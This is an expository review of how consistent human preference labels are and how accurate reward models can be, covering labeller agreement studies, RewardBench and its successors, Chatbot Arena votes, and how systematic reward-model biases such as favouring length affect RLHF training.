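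The 18.6 percent figure is also hard to reproduce. In the appendix, the researchers drew groups of five labellers and compared their majority verdicts. Using only consistent labellers changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only inconsistent ones changed it on 11. The total of 28 would be 18.7 percent of 150 requests, so the 18.6 percent may combine both tests. If so, removing inconsistent labellers changed only about 11 percent of verdicts.

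The researchers measured inconsistency by how widely a person's scores varied among requests on the same theme, relative to that person's scores in general, not by whether the person changed an answer. Someone who scores mild requests about child safety lower than severe ones will therefore look less consistent than someone who scores them all near 100. This could help explain why "consistent" labellers gave higher harm scores, even if everyone's opinions were stable.

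### Justifying a choice they did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a more direct test of whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogues and explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They did not object in 91 percent of these cases.

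One participant had chosen a response that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet. The participant praised this second response for "specific and accurate information".

Wu tested whether people would object to a swap, not whether they would make the same choice twice, so the result doesn't show that 91 percent of preferences are empty. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and some explanations matched the response the person had really chosen. The responses were also short, at 50 to 500 characters, and the participants never saw the pair side by side again.

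The result weakens the common practice of using labellers' written explanations to check quality. A sensible explanation doesn't prove that a labeller chose for that reason, since people can also give one for the response they rejected.

### Fatigue and the labeller's state

Tiredness or distress could also change what a labeller prefers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labellers under sustained strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They propose an audit but present no data from labellers. Much of the evidence they cite about working conditions comes from content moderation, which exposes people to violent material more often than ordinary comparisons do.

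Its main argument is that if strain pushes many labellers in the same direction, its effect would not average out as random slips do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strain affects 20 percent of labels and makes labellers 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. The overall preference for that response then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, however many labels the developer collects.

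Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether labellers' choices change over a work session, after a run of distressing prompts, or when a company changes its rules. Their planned pilot would measure the emotional style of model responses, so it could not show that strain had changed labellers' choices. Showing that would require labellers' work histories or a controlled experiment.

The little data available on how timing affects labels comes from other kinds of labelling. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, and "annoying" was one of the labels. Each person's set included 80 hidden repeats. One person gave the same label again on 61 of them, and the other on 67. One person's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6 percent in one batch to 10 percent in another, which was labelled on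 a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the rise looks more like a change of standard between days than growing fatigue.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how often people agreed on the sentiment of tweets, using kappa. Kappa was 0.98 when they labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.33 lower when they labelled it more than a day apart. The long gaps were mostly in later batches, when the labellers had more academic work, so workload or something else about those batches may explain the drop.

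### What unstable labels can still teach

Unstable labels can still be useful. If someone would choose response A 75 percent of the time, two of their answers will agree only 62.5 percent of the time, but enough answers will reveal the preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences can be reasonable, but they object to treating answers driven by wording or presentation order the same way. Developers can cancel the effect of order by showing each response first half the time, but they can't use randomisation to remove the effect of a liking for confident prose, because the confidence is part of the response.

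Kreutzer and colleagues showed that imperfect judgements can improve a model. They trained a reward model on ratings of 800 translations, from people whose agreement with each other was only 0.28 after correcting for how each person used the scale. Training the translation system with this reward model raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by more than one point. An earlier project, however, had failed to learn from 148,000 customer ratings of translated product titles, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) suggests that noise may have been the reason.

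Wu's training experiments show how noise below that point affects a reward model. Randomly flipping 10 percent of the labels in Anthropic's data lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61 percent with 30 percent flipped. The gaps between the model's scores shrank much faster, halving when about 16 percent of labels were flipped. Flipping the labels on the closest 30 percent of pairs did far more damage than flipping them on the clearest 30 percent. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a labeller who can't decide would reverse only about half, so this result is a better guide to the effect of a shared bias on close pairs than to that of ordinary indecision.

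A personal reward model benefits less from averaging, because pooling everyone's labels also averages away their individual tastes. It needs repeated evidence from one person, or from people known to share that person's preferences. Checking whether someone's labels are consistent enough to model also takes many repeated comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per labeller, and estimate that repeating 5 percent of a $5,000 project would cost $250. But with 20 repeats, a measured self-agreement of 70 percent has a margin of error of about ±20 points, which is too wide to tell a fairly consistent labeller from one who is guessing.

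## Expert comparisons of research reports, 2026

Highly educated labellers with written guidelines still often disagree when they compare long reports. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair, and two experts chose the same report 71.4 percent of the time. The paper calls this figure a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on the labels, but a much higher bound is consistent with its data.

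### Two reports in a quarter of an hour

The questions called for research and a structured answer. One was which real breed most likely inspired the Cheshire Cat, and what coat and eye colours that breed usually has. Two language models wrote several reports per question. Human reviewers and an AI checker then removed reports with evident factual errors, muddled citations or no real reasoning, and kept the best two. This selection deliberately made many of the pairs close in quality, and it left few obvious mistakes for the experts to agree on.

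The experts had at least a master's degree and had to match the researchers' verdicts on 80 percent of 20 practice pairs. The guidelines required them to read both reports in full, reread them side by side and pick one, with no ties. If a report was better in one way and worse in another, they were to put answering the question first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Accuracy was not a separate criterion, although usefulness included backing claims with evidence.

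Lv and colleagues encouraged experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of reports and flagged comparisons that took under three minutes. They don't give the length of the reports. At 240 words a minute, an expert can read 3,600 words in 15 minutes, which is enough to read two reports of about 900 words twice. If the reports were longer, the experts must have skimmed. They were also supposed to check that citations supported the claims, but professional fact-checkers needed three minutes per claim, and at that rate five checks would take all 15 minutes. Lv and colleagues don't report how often experts opened a source. They paid the experts by the pair, which rewards speed.

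All three experts agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.428 overall, 0.503 for law, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. On balanced pairs, the law and arts kappas correspond to about 75 and 67 percent raw agreement between two experts. Lv and colleagues attribute the higher agreement on law to law being easier to verify and art being more subjective. That is plausible, but the two reports in each law pair may also have differed more in quality.

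Quality control may have raised all these figures. The researchers reviewed batches with a kappa below 0.4 and sent low-confidence pairs back for new labels.

### Learning a rubric from the experts' choices

A rubric is a list of grading criteria. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write one for each question, typically with about 13 items. Each item has a description and a weight, from 5 for something essential down to −2 for a serious error. A separate language model then rates how well a report fits each description, from 1 to 10, and the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The report's score is

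S = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where w is an item's weight and v its rescaled rating.

In training, the generator writes eight rubrics for each question. A rubric gets +1 if it scores the experts' preferred report higher and −1 if it doesn't. Another AI also rates the rubric itself, which adds up to 4 points, and an invalid format subtracts one point. Training makes the generator more likely to write rubrics with above-average rewards. The generator never sees the reports, so it has to predict what will matter to the experts from the question alone.

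The table shows how often each method picked the majority label on held-out pairs.

| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Score each report directly | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| Compare the two reports directly | 59.9% | 54.5% |
| Write a rubric without special training | 60.8% | 58.5% |
| Learn to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | – | 59.6% |
| Train on an AI's opinion of the rubric | – | 61.5% |
| Train on the experts' preferences | – | 64.8% |
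| Train on both | – | 65.7% |

Training on the experts' preferences clearly helped. It raised the smaller Qwen model's score above GPT-5's, which was not trained on these labels. But the test set had only about 570 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points, and the last two rows differ by only five pairs.

A general rubric written by people, the same for every question, got 48.8 percent, close to the result expected from guessing. This may partly reflect ties, because the accuracy formula counts a tied score as an error and a short general rubric may produce many ties. On average, the rubric scored the preferred report higher, by 0.19 standard deviations of the score gap. If there were no ties and the gaps were normally distributed, that would mean about 58 percent accuracy. The fully trained generator's lead over GPT-5's rubrics is also modest by this measure, at 0.38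 against 0.33.

The comparison does not include an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. Such a model could learn directly from the reports instead of through a rubric, so it might do better than 65.7 percent.

The rubrics were still useful for training. When Lv and colleagues used them to reward a research agent, its score on a public test rose from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 using GPT-5's rubrics. An AI judge gave those scores, so it is not yet known whether people would notice the same improvement.

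### Is 71.4 percent an upper bound?

The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is at least the rate at which two people agree. If two experts agree 71.4 percent of the time, the best possible predictor of one expert's choice would be right somewhere between 71.4 and 82.7 percent of the time. Lv and colleagues tested their model against the majority choice of three experts, for which the ceiling can be higher.

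Two simple models of the experts show how wide the range is. The first assumes that every pair is equally contested, with a share p of experts preferring the better-liked report. Three experts are unanimous with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, and setting this to 0.578 gives p = 0.83. The majority of three favours the better-liked report with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 92 percent, so a reward model that always picked that report would have 92 percent accuracy against the majority.

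Suppose that experts all agree on a share c of pairs and flip coins on the rest. Three coin flips match a quarter of the time, so all three experts agree on a share c + (1 − c)/4 of pairs. Setting this equal to 0.578 gives c = 0.44. The best predictor is right on all the pairs where experts always agree and on half of the others, for an accuracy of 72 percent.

| | Every pair equally contested | Clear pairs and coin flips |
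|---|---|---|
| Pairs with unanimous labels | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Best possible accuracy, all pairs | 92% | 72% |
| Best possible accuracy, pairs split 2–1 | 83% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a fourth expert, all pairs | 78% | 72% |

If the experts judge independently and come from one population, any other pattern of disagreement with the same unanimity has a ceiling between 72 and 92 percent. (A unanimity rate of 57.8 percent implies 71.9 percent agreement between two experts, not 71.4, but the half-point difference hardly matters here.)

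The trained rubrics are therefore between 6 and 27 points below the ceiling. Even a 6-point gap is about three standard errors, so some of the shortfall probably comes from the model. A fourth expert would also be more accurate than the model, at 72 to 78 percent on the same test.

Lv and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. The model got 34.3 percent of pairs wrong. If the coin-flip model holds, 28 of those 34 points are unavoidable, and the paper is right. If every pair is equally contested, fewer than 8 are unavoidable, and most of the error comes from the rubrics or the AI that applies them. That AI is given the question, a rubric item and the report, but not the cited sources, so it can't check whether a citation supports a claim.

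Overall agreement can't show whether the pairs that split 2–1 are all coin flips. Three forced choices can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the share of unanimous pairs is the only information they give about how disagreement is distributed. Lv and colleagues could learn more from their existing results by reporting accuracy separately for the roughly 240 test pairs that split 2–1. If those pairs are all coin flips, no model can score above 50 percent on them except by luck, so a clearly higher score would rule out the coin-flip model.

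### Models that exceed human agreement

In other projects, AI judges have agreed with a human reference more often than two people agree with each other. Hwang and colleagues list one case, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), where the judge agreed with the human preference on 71.3 percent of pairs of research reports and human agreement was 68.4 percent. That preference came from the average scores of three experts, which are less noisy than one expert's scores. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns that such a result doesn't mean the AI has outperformed the experts.

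Medical data provide a stricter test, because verdicts are compared with those of one physician at a time. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians judged whether chatbot responses met particular criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored an open model, Gemma-4-31B, against each physician's verdict, and did the same for the other physicians who had judged the same item. The model scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. The model's 95 percent interval, 0.692 to 0.705, is entirely above the physicians' score, so agreement between physicians was not an upper bound on the model's score.

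The highest agreement with human preferences on research reports comes from *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its AI judge combined task-specific criteria, direct comparisons and checks of important claims against outside sources. It matched 69 of 80 human preferences, or 86 percent, with a margin of error of about eight points. Allowing ties made exact matches harder, but the reports came from seven systems, and the sample deliberately included pairs with large gaps in machine-assigned scores. Those pairs were probably easier than Lv and colleagues' filtered pairs, so the result doesn't show that 86 percent is possible on the earlier data.

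### Professionals and physicians

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs, spreadsheets and engineering designs. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The professionals agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7 percent of the time.

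GDPval's 70.8 percent isn't directly comparable with the 71.4 percent for research reports, because the scoring is different. GDPval allows ties and measures agreement as the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, where H is 1 if a grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If one grader picks a tie and another picks a winner, that counts as half agreement. Two people who picked among the three options at random would score 56 percent on average, compared with 50 percent if they had to pick a winner. Agreement in GDPval was also higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

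The treatment of ties matters even more for Hwang and colleagues, whose experts spent 45 to 50 minutes ranking three reports. Exact agreement was only 55.0 percent. They say it rises to 82.9 percent with half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other doesn't, but half credit could raise it to at most 77.5 percent, even if every disagreement were of this kind. The 82.9 percent figure makes sense if they gave full credit, in which case half credit would produce about 69 percent, close to the GDPval result.

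The HealthBench physicians had a narrower task than choosing between two long responses. They answered yes or no to one criterion, such as whether a response sought missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. Nearly all cases had two physicians, so they agreed about 77.5 percent of the time.

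This is higher than for the research reports, but 77 percent of all verdicts were "met", so two physicians would agree on about 65 percent of cases by chance. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.37, slightly below the 0.428 for research reports. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of items, with a kappa of 0.512. Splitting a judgement into yes-or-no questions doesn't guarantee more agreement than asking which report is better.

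### Does expertise help?

Experts can notice mistakes that others miss, but they also have more specific ideas of what a good answer needs. Hwang and colleagues found that an AI judge agreed with experts in 65.0 percent of 60 comparisons when the questions were in or near the experts' field, and in 57.3 percent of 75 comparisons when the experts had written the questions themselves. The difference could be due to chance, and the study measured agreement with an AI, not between experts. Still, the experts valued different things. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

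Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when they judged cases in their own specialty. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged. Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4 percent where only the medical question was uncertain and 13.2 percent where nothing was. So a project might gain more by clarifying its questions than by hiring specialists, although ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

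Professional training can also produce firm disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric and then used it to rate 360 chatbot responses. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most on responses about suicide and self-harm, where each had a consistent view of how much risk to accept and how directive a chatbot should be.

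### Better judgement or a standard verdict

Yang and colleagues compared rubrics with direct choices on the same legal tasks. The output intended to be better won 66.9 percent of direct choices, but when lawyers scored outputs with expert-written rubrics, it scored higher only 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring with a rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes per judgement, and a direct choice took 1.9.

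This is partly because about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. If an excellent contract and an adequate one both include the required clause, both get the point, even if one clause is much better drafted.

But much of the advantage of direct choices came from length, as the lawyers' second round of judgements showed. In that round, the weaker output was the longer one. If the excellent output gained as much from being longer as it lost from being shorter, averaging the two rounds removes the effect of length, and the lawyers preferred the excellent output 57 percent of the time. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2 percent, though length may have affected the rubric scores too.

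*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria did not consistently make AI graders agree more with human graders than a single overall judgement did. The result depended on how complex the original rubric was and how the researchers combined the separate scores.

A rubric can make verdicts consistent without making them better, as would a rule that the shorter answer always wins. Lv and colleagues tested a general rubric that applied the same criteria to every report, but it predicted the experts' choices poorly.

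Their trained generator avoids that problem by learning from what experts chose, but it also learns to overlook what they overlooked. It is also limited by its instructions, which let it add up to 5 points for a merit but subtract no more than 2 for an error. In one sample rubric, for a report on common network failures, clear structure has a weight of 5 and technical errors have a weight of −2. With the other items equal, a well-organised report full of technical mistakes would score higher than an accurate one with no clear structure.

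## Reward-model benchmarks and the origin of the 60 to 70 percent figure

Others had treated an agreement rate as a limit on accuracy before Lv and colleagues did. The best-known example is *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024), in which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced RewardBench, a test for reward models. They wanted a new test partly because older sets of human preferences, such as Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's summaries, "are known to have ceilings on accuracy between 60 and 70%".

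### How an agreement rate became a ceiling

Lambert and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues for this figure, but Wang and colleagues give about 60 to 70 percent as the rate at which labellers agree. That estimate is based on Anthropic's 63 percent and the 72.6 percent that OpenAI measured for InstructGPT.

Both numbers have been repeated without their context. Anthropic's measures how often researchers agreed with labellers, so it doesn't limit how well a model can predict the labellers. OpenAI's is above 70 percent, and it comes from customers' requests, whereas Lambert and colleagues were writing about summaries.

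Even when an agreement rate is measured with the right people on the right pairs, it gives only the lowest possible ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. By the formula in the first section, the ceiling could be as high as 72 percent if agreement is 60 percent, and as high as 82 percent if agreement is 70 percent.

Reward models had also passed 70 percent accuracy before the claim appeared. Meta's helpfulness model did so in 2023 on both Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and OpenAI's summaries.

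RewardBench's own results add less evidence than they appear to. One model averaged 75.3 percent across four older test sets. Two of those sets were the dialogues and summaries in the claim. The others were 221 comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers and a collection based on Reddit votes, on which other reward models have scored about 86 and 80 percent, respectively. If this model scored the same on those two, its average on the dialogues and summaries was only 68 percent.

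The claim was probably easy to believe because many reward models scored in the 60s, and an agreement rate in the same range seemed to explain those scores.

### Pairs with a clear winner

To avoid noisy labels, Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from 2,985 pairs in which one response is better for a reason that people can check. People verified the chosen and rejected responses. About a third of the pairs compare correct code with buggy code. Others compare a correct maths solution with a wrong one, or a refusal with a harmful answer. Some of the ordinary chat pairs are very easy, such as those comparing GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca, a much weaker model with seven billion parameters. In the hardest chat pairs, the rejected response is well written but answers a slightly different question.

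Guessing gives 50 percent on this test, and a perfect reward model should score 100. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nemotron-70B, a reward model from NVIDIA, scored 94.1 percent in October 2024, the highest of more than 140 models on the public ranking at the time.

The 94.1 percent score is the average of four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. It leaves out the four older preference sets, which Lambert and colleagues originally included as a fifth category with half weight. So a reward model could score 94.1 percent without predicting contested human choices any better than before.

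Nemotron-70B's training data also contained few contested choices. Three to five people labelled each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. NVIDIA kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the 10 percent of pairs where even those differed by more than two points. It also removed the 22 percent whose average rounded to zero, which happens when two people slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other. This filtering raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878 by removing most of the disagreement.

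Some RewardBench pairs also contained accidental clues. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the correct maths solutions put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect ones put it under a heading. A reward model could learn to prefer the box without checking the maths. GPT-4 also labelled the better response in some of the hard chat pairs, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

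### Sixteen thousand votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests how well reward models predict ordinary human choices. It uses 16,038 preference labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see responses from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one. The labels come from 6,120 people and cover 20 popular chatbots. The researchers ignored ties when they measured accuracy, so guessing would score 50 percent, but they did not remove other close or contested pairs.

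The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6 percent of the votes. The best single AI judge, GPT-4o, matched 67.7 percent, and a group of AI judges matched 68.6 percent. A baseline that scored responses only by their length matched 59.8 percent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nemotron-70B matched 64.2 percent of the same votes, 30 points below its RewardBench score.

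Each pair of responses has only one vote, so nobody knows how often a second person would have made the same choice. The votes therefore don't establish where the ceiling on accuracy is, although every result in 2024 seemed to confirm that it was just below 70 percent.

The other half of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, gives a reason to doubt that disagreement explained these scores. It uses questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as maths, science and programming. A chatbot answered each question 32 times, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. The reward model then had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one from the same chatbot.

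These labels don't involve any disagreement between people, so a perfect reward model could score close to 100 percent. Athene-RM-70B averaged only 69 percent, and no reward model or AI judge in the comparison did better. The results on human votes are similar, so the two are easy to confuse. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Athene was right only 59 percent of the time. A reward model's accuracy can therefore be in the 60s entirely because of its own mistakes.

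### Past 70 percent

Liu and colleagues passed the supposed ceiling a year later. Their reward model, with only eight billion parameters, matched 77.3 percent of the same Chatbot Arena votes, and an experimental version matched 79.8 percent. The true ceiling on these votes must therefore be at least 79.8 percent. By the formula in the first section, two voters drawn from the same population would agree on at least 68 percent of the pairs.

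A model can get a high score if test questions leak into its training data, so Liu and colleagues removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a test prompt. They later searched both prompts and responses for runs as short as five and found no real leaks.

The researchers trained the 77.3 percent model on 26 million pairs from public collections. People labelled a small share of the pairs under strict rules, which required them to look up factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. Language models labelled many more pairs after seeing similar human-labelled examples. In the largest stage, the researchers used two reward models to filter the data, which removed many labels that conflicted with the models' predictions.

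In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 percent across several benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. It rose to 72.1 when labellers also saw an AI-written description of what a good response needed, specific to each pair, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. Most of the gain came from helping labellers check the responses, which fits the evidence that they miss errors they have no time or means to look up.

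Accuracy also depended on the starting model. Qwen3-8B, another eight-billion-parameter model, matched only 70.6 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes after training on the same 26 million pairs.

Other recent benchmarks avoid human disagreement. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made guessing harder by asking the reward model to find one good response among four. Guessing then gives 25 percent in five of the six categories. The sources of the labels vary:

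- For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree that a response was accurate or inaccurate. The researchers dropped responses on which they disagreed.
- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checked each response.
- For maths, the researchers took the most common answer as correct and then checked every item by hand.
- For safety, GPT-4o applied written rules, and the researchers avoided areas where users might reasonably disagree.
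- For staying on topic, the rejected responses answered an altered version of the prompt. The researchers checked this method but not every response.

The researchers wrote the sixth category themselves, with help from AI. It contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores all the right answers above all the wrong ones and doesn't strongly prefer one right answer to another, such as red to green. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often picked a firm winner when people had none, and this category tests for that habit.

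Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score in the original paper, 77.2 percent. If we correct for guessing as kappa does, that is roughly equivalent to 85 percent on a test with two options.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* describes a larger NVIDIA collection with more than 40,000 response pairs. Three to five people judged each pair. Some had relevant degrees or programming experience, and all could search the web but not use language models. NVIDIA again removed pairs with large disagreements and excluded from training those whose ratings averaged zero. It tested the resulting reward models on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. In each human-checked RM-Bench pair, the wrong response is a good response with an error inserted, sometimes by changing a single word.

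In the hardest RM-Bench pairs, the wrong response is longer or better formatted than the correct one. Nemotron-70B, which scored 94.1 percent on RewardBench, chose correctly on only 48 percent of these pairs, slightly worse than guessing. A new reward model trained on the English part of NVIDIA's collection got 71 percent, and one trained on the other languages got 80 percent.

The table shows scores from Liu and colleagues for Nemotron-70B and the experimental version of their own model.

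| Test | What decides the right answer | Guessing | Nemotron-70B | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pairs with a checked winner | 50% | 93.9% | 97.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | Programs, AI judges and researchers | 25% in most categories | 76.7% | 86.5% |
| RM-Bench | Errors inserted into good responses | 50% | 72.2% | 96.0% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | One person's choice | 50% | 64.2% | 79.8% |
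| Correctness tests from Frick and colleagues | Automatic checks | 50% | 63.2% | 87.2% |

Skywork scores lowest on the human votes. Disagreement may well account for much of the remaining 20 percent, but the data can't show how much.

The 2026 results on narrower collections range from 61.5 percent for research hypotheses to 86 percent for the AI judge in *CompareDR*. As with Meta's comparisons, accuracy depends so much on the choice of pairs that no single range describes how accurate reward models are.

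### Does accuracy matter for training?

Developers care about accuracy mainly because they hope a more accurate reward model will produce a better chatbot. Frick and colleagues tested this by training nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, each with a different reward model. The Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly selected rank became the rejected one. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on such pairs. People on Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting chatbots, without knowing which was which.

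The original Llama model had an Arena score of 1178. Training with Athene-RM-70B raised it to 1216, which means people would prefer the new version over the original about 55 percent of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced chatbots that scored slightly below the original, though those differences could be chance.

Accuracy was the best predictor of the final score among the measures that Frick and colleagues calculated from the human votes. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the results of training. The correlation is about 0.71 when calculated from the published numbers using only each reward model's overall accuracy on the votes. With nine reward models, the 95 percent interval around 0.71 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

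The result also depends heavily on two of the nine reward models, Athene-RM-70B and its smaller version, which had the highest accuracy and produced the two best chatbots. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.3. Several of the researchers who ran the study had also built these two models. Accuracy and the final scores both came from votes on the same website, so a reward model that had learned the site's users' taste for a particular style would do well on both.

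RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final results. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models with high RewardBench scores. Score differences among such models may reflect accidental clues in the test more than real ability. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 31 open reward models. Models with higher RewardBench scores generally did better on newer tests too, but those that scored above 90 percent on RewardBench often did no better on the newer tests than those that scored about 80 percent.

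Malik and colleagues found that how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results depends on how a developer uses the reward model. When each of 113 reward models picked the best of 16 responses for every question in several standard tests, the models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with their results (0.87).

They then used 17 reward models in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the language model repeatedly writes new responses and the reward model scores them. The reward models with the lowest RewardBench 2 scores gave worse results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 percent worked about equally well. Some with higher scores barely helped. These had started from a different version of Llama than the language model being trained, and this mismatch mattered more than accuracy.

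NVIDIA's experiments with *HelpSteer3-Preference* produced an even stranger order. NVIDIA used three reward models to train copies of the same chatbot, then tested the copies on Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests where an AI judges the responses.

| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | Arena Hard score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on other languages | 82.4% | 69.8 |
| Trained on English data | 79.9% | 87.0 |
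| Nemotron-70B | 70.7% | 80.7 |

The chatbot scored 62.4 before training, so training with each of the three reward models raised its score, but the most accurate one raised it least. Each run used prompts from its reward model's training data, so the prompts may explain part of the difference. The AI judge may also have given longer responses higher scores. Length influenced the English reward model more than the multilingual one, so a chatbot trained with the English model could have learned to write longer responses.

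### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

A reward model that is right only 65 percent of the time can still be useful, because training doesn't depend on any single comparison. Suppose that the true quality of responses and the reward model's scores both follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

For an accuracy of 65 percent, ρ is 0.45. The best of 16 random responses is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. Picking the response with the highest reward score of the 16 gives an average gain of 0.45 × 1.77, or 0.80 standard deviations. A response at that level is better than about 79 percent of the model's responses. Training on many such choices can make responses of this quality more common.

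This works if the reward model's errors are unrelated to each other. Suppose a reward model makes 350 errors in 1,000 comparisons, and the errors have nothing to do with length. About half will favour the longer response and half the shorter, with a typical difference of about 19, or 5 percent of the errors. With 100 times as many comparisons, the difference will typically be only about 0.5 percent of the errors, so they will have almost no effect on the length of the responses during training.

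But if 300 of the 350 errors favour the longer response, that is 250 more than favour the shorter one, and with 100 times as many comparisons the difference is 25,000. The bias stays the same share of the data as the developer collects more, and the chatbot learns to write longer responses. The same would happen if the errors favoured confident wording or invented links.

Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots in their Chatbot Arena data and compared the ranking with the one from human votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an earlier Skywork model, matched only 56.6 percent of individual votes, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the human one. The length baseline matched more votes, 59.8 percent, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34, because its errors all favoured chatbots that write long responses and so didn't cancel out.

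Although that Skywork model ranked chatbots well, the chatbot trained with it did no better than the original Llama. In training, a reward model has to compare responses from the same chatbot, and the ability to rank chatbots by general quality probably helps little with that.

Many reward models share some of the length baseline's weakness. When people had voted for the shorter response, Athene-RM-70B agreed with them only 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent overall. Starling-RM-34B agreed with those votes only 39.2 percent of the time.

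Choosing from more responses can make such a weakness worse. A larger set is more likely to contain an excellent response, but also a bad one that the reward model scores too highly. In Frick and colleagues' programming test, many reward models picked better programs as the number of candidates grew, but worse ones as it grew further.
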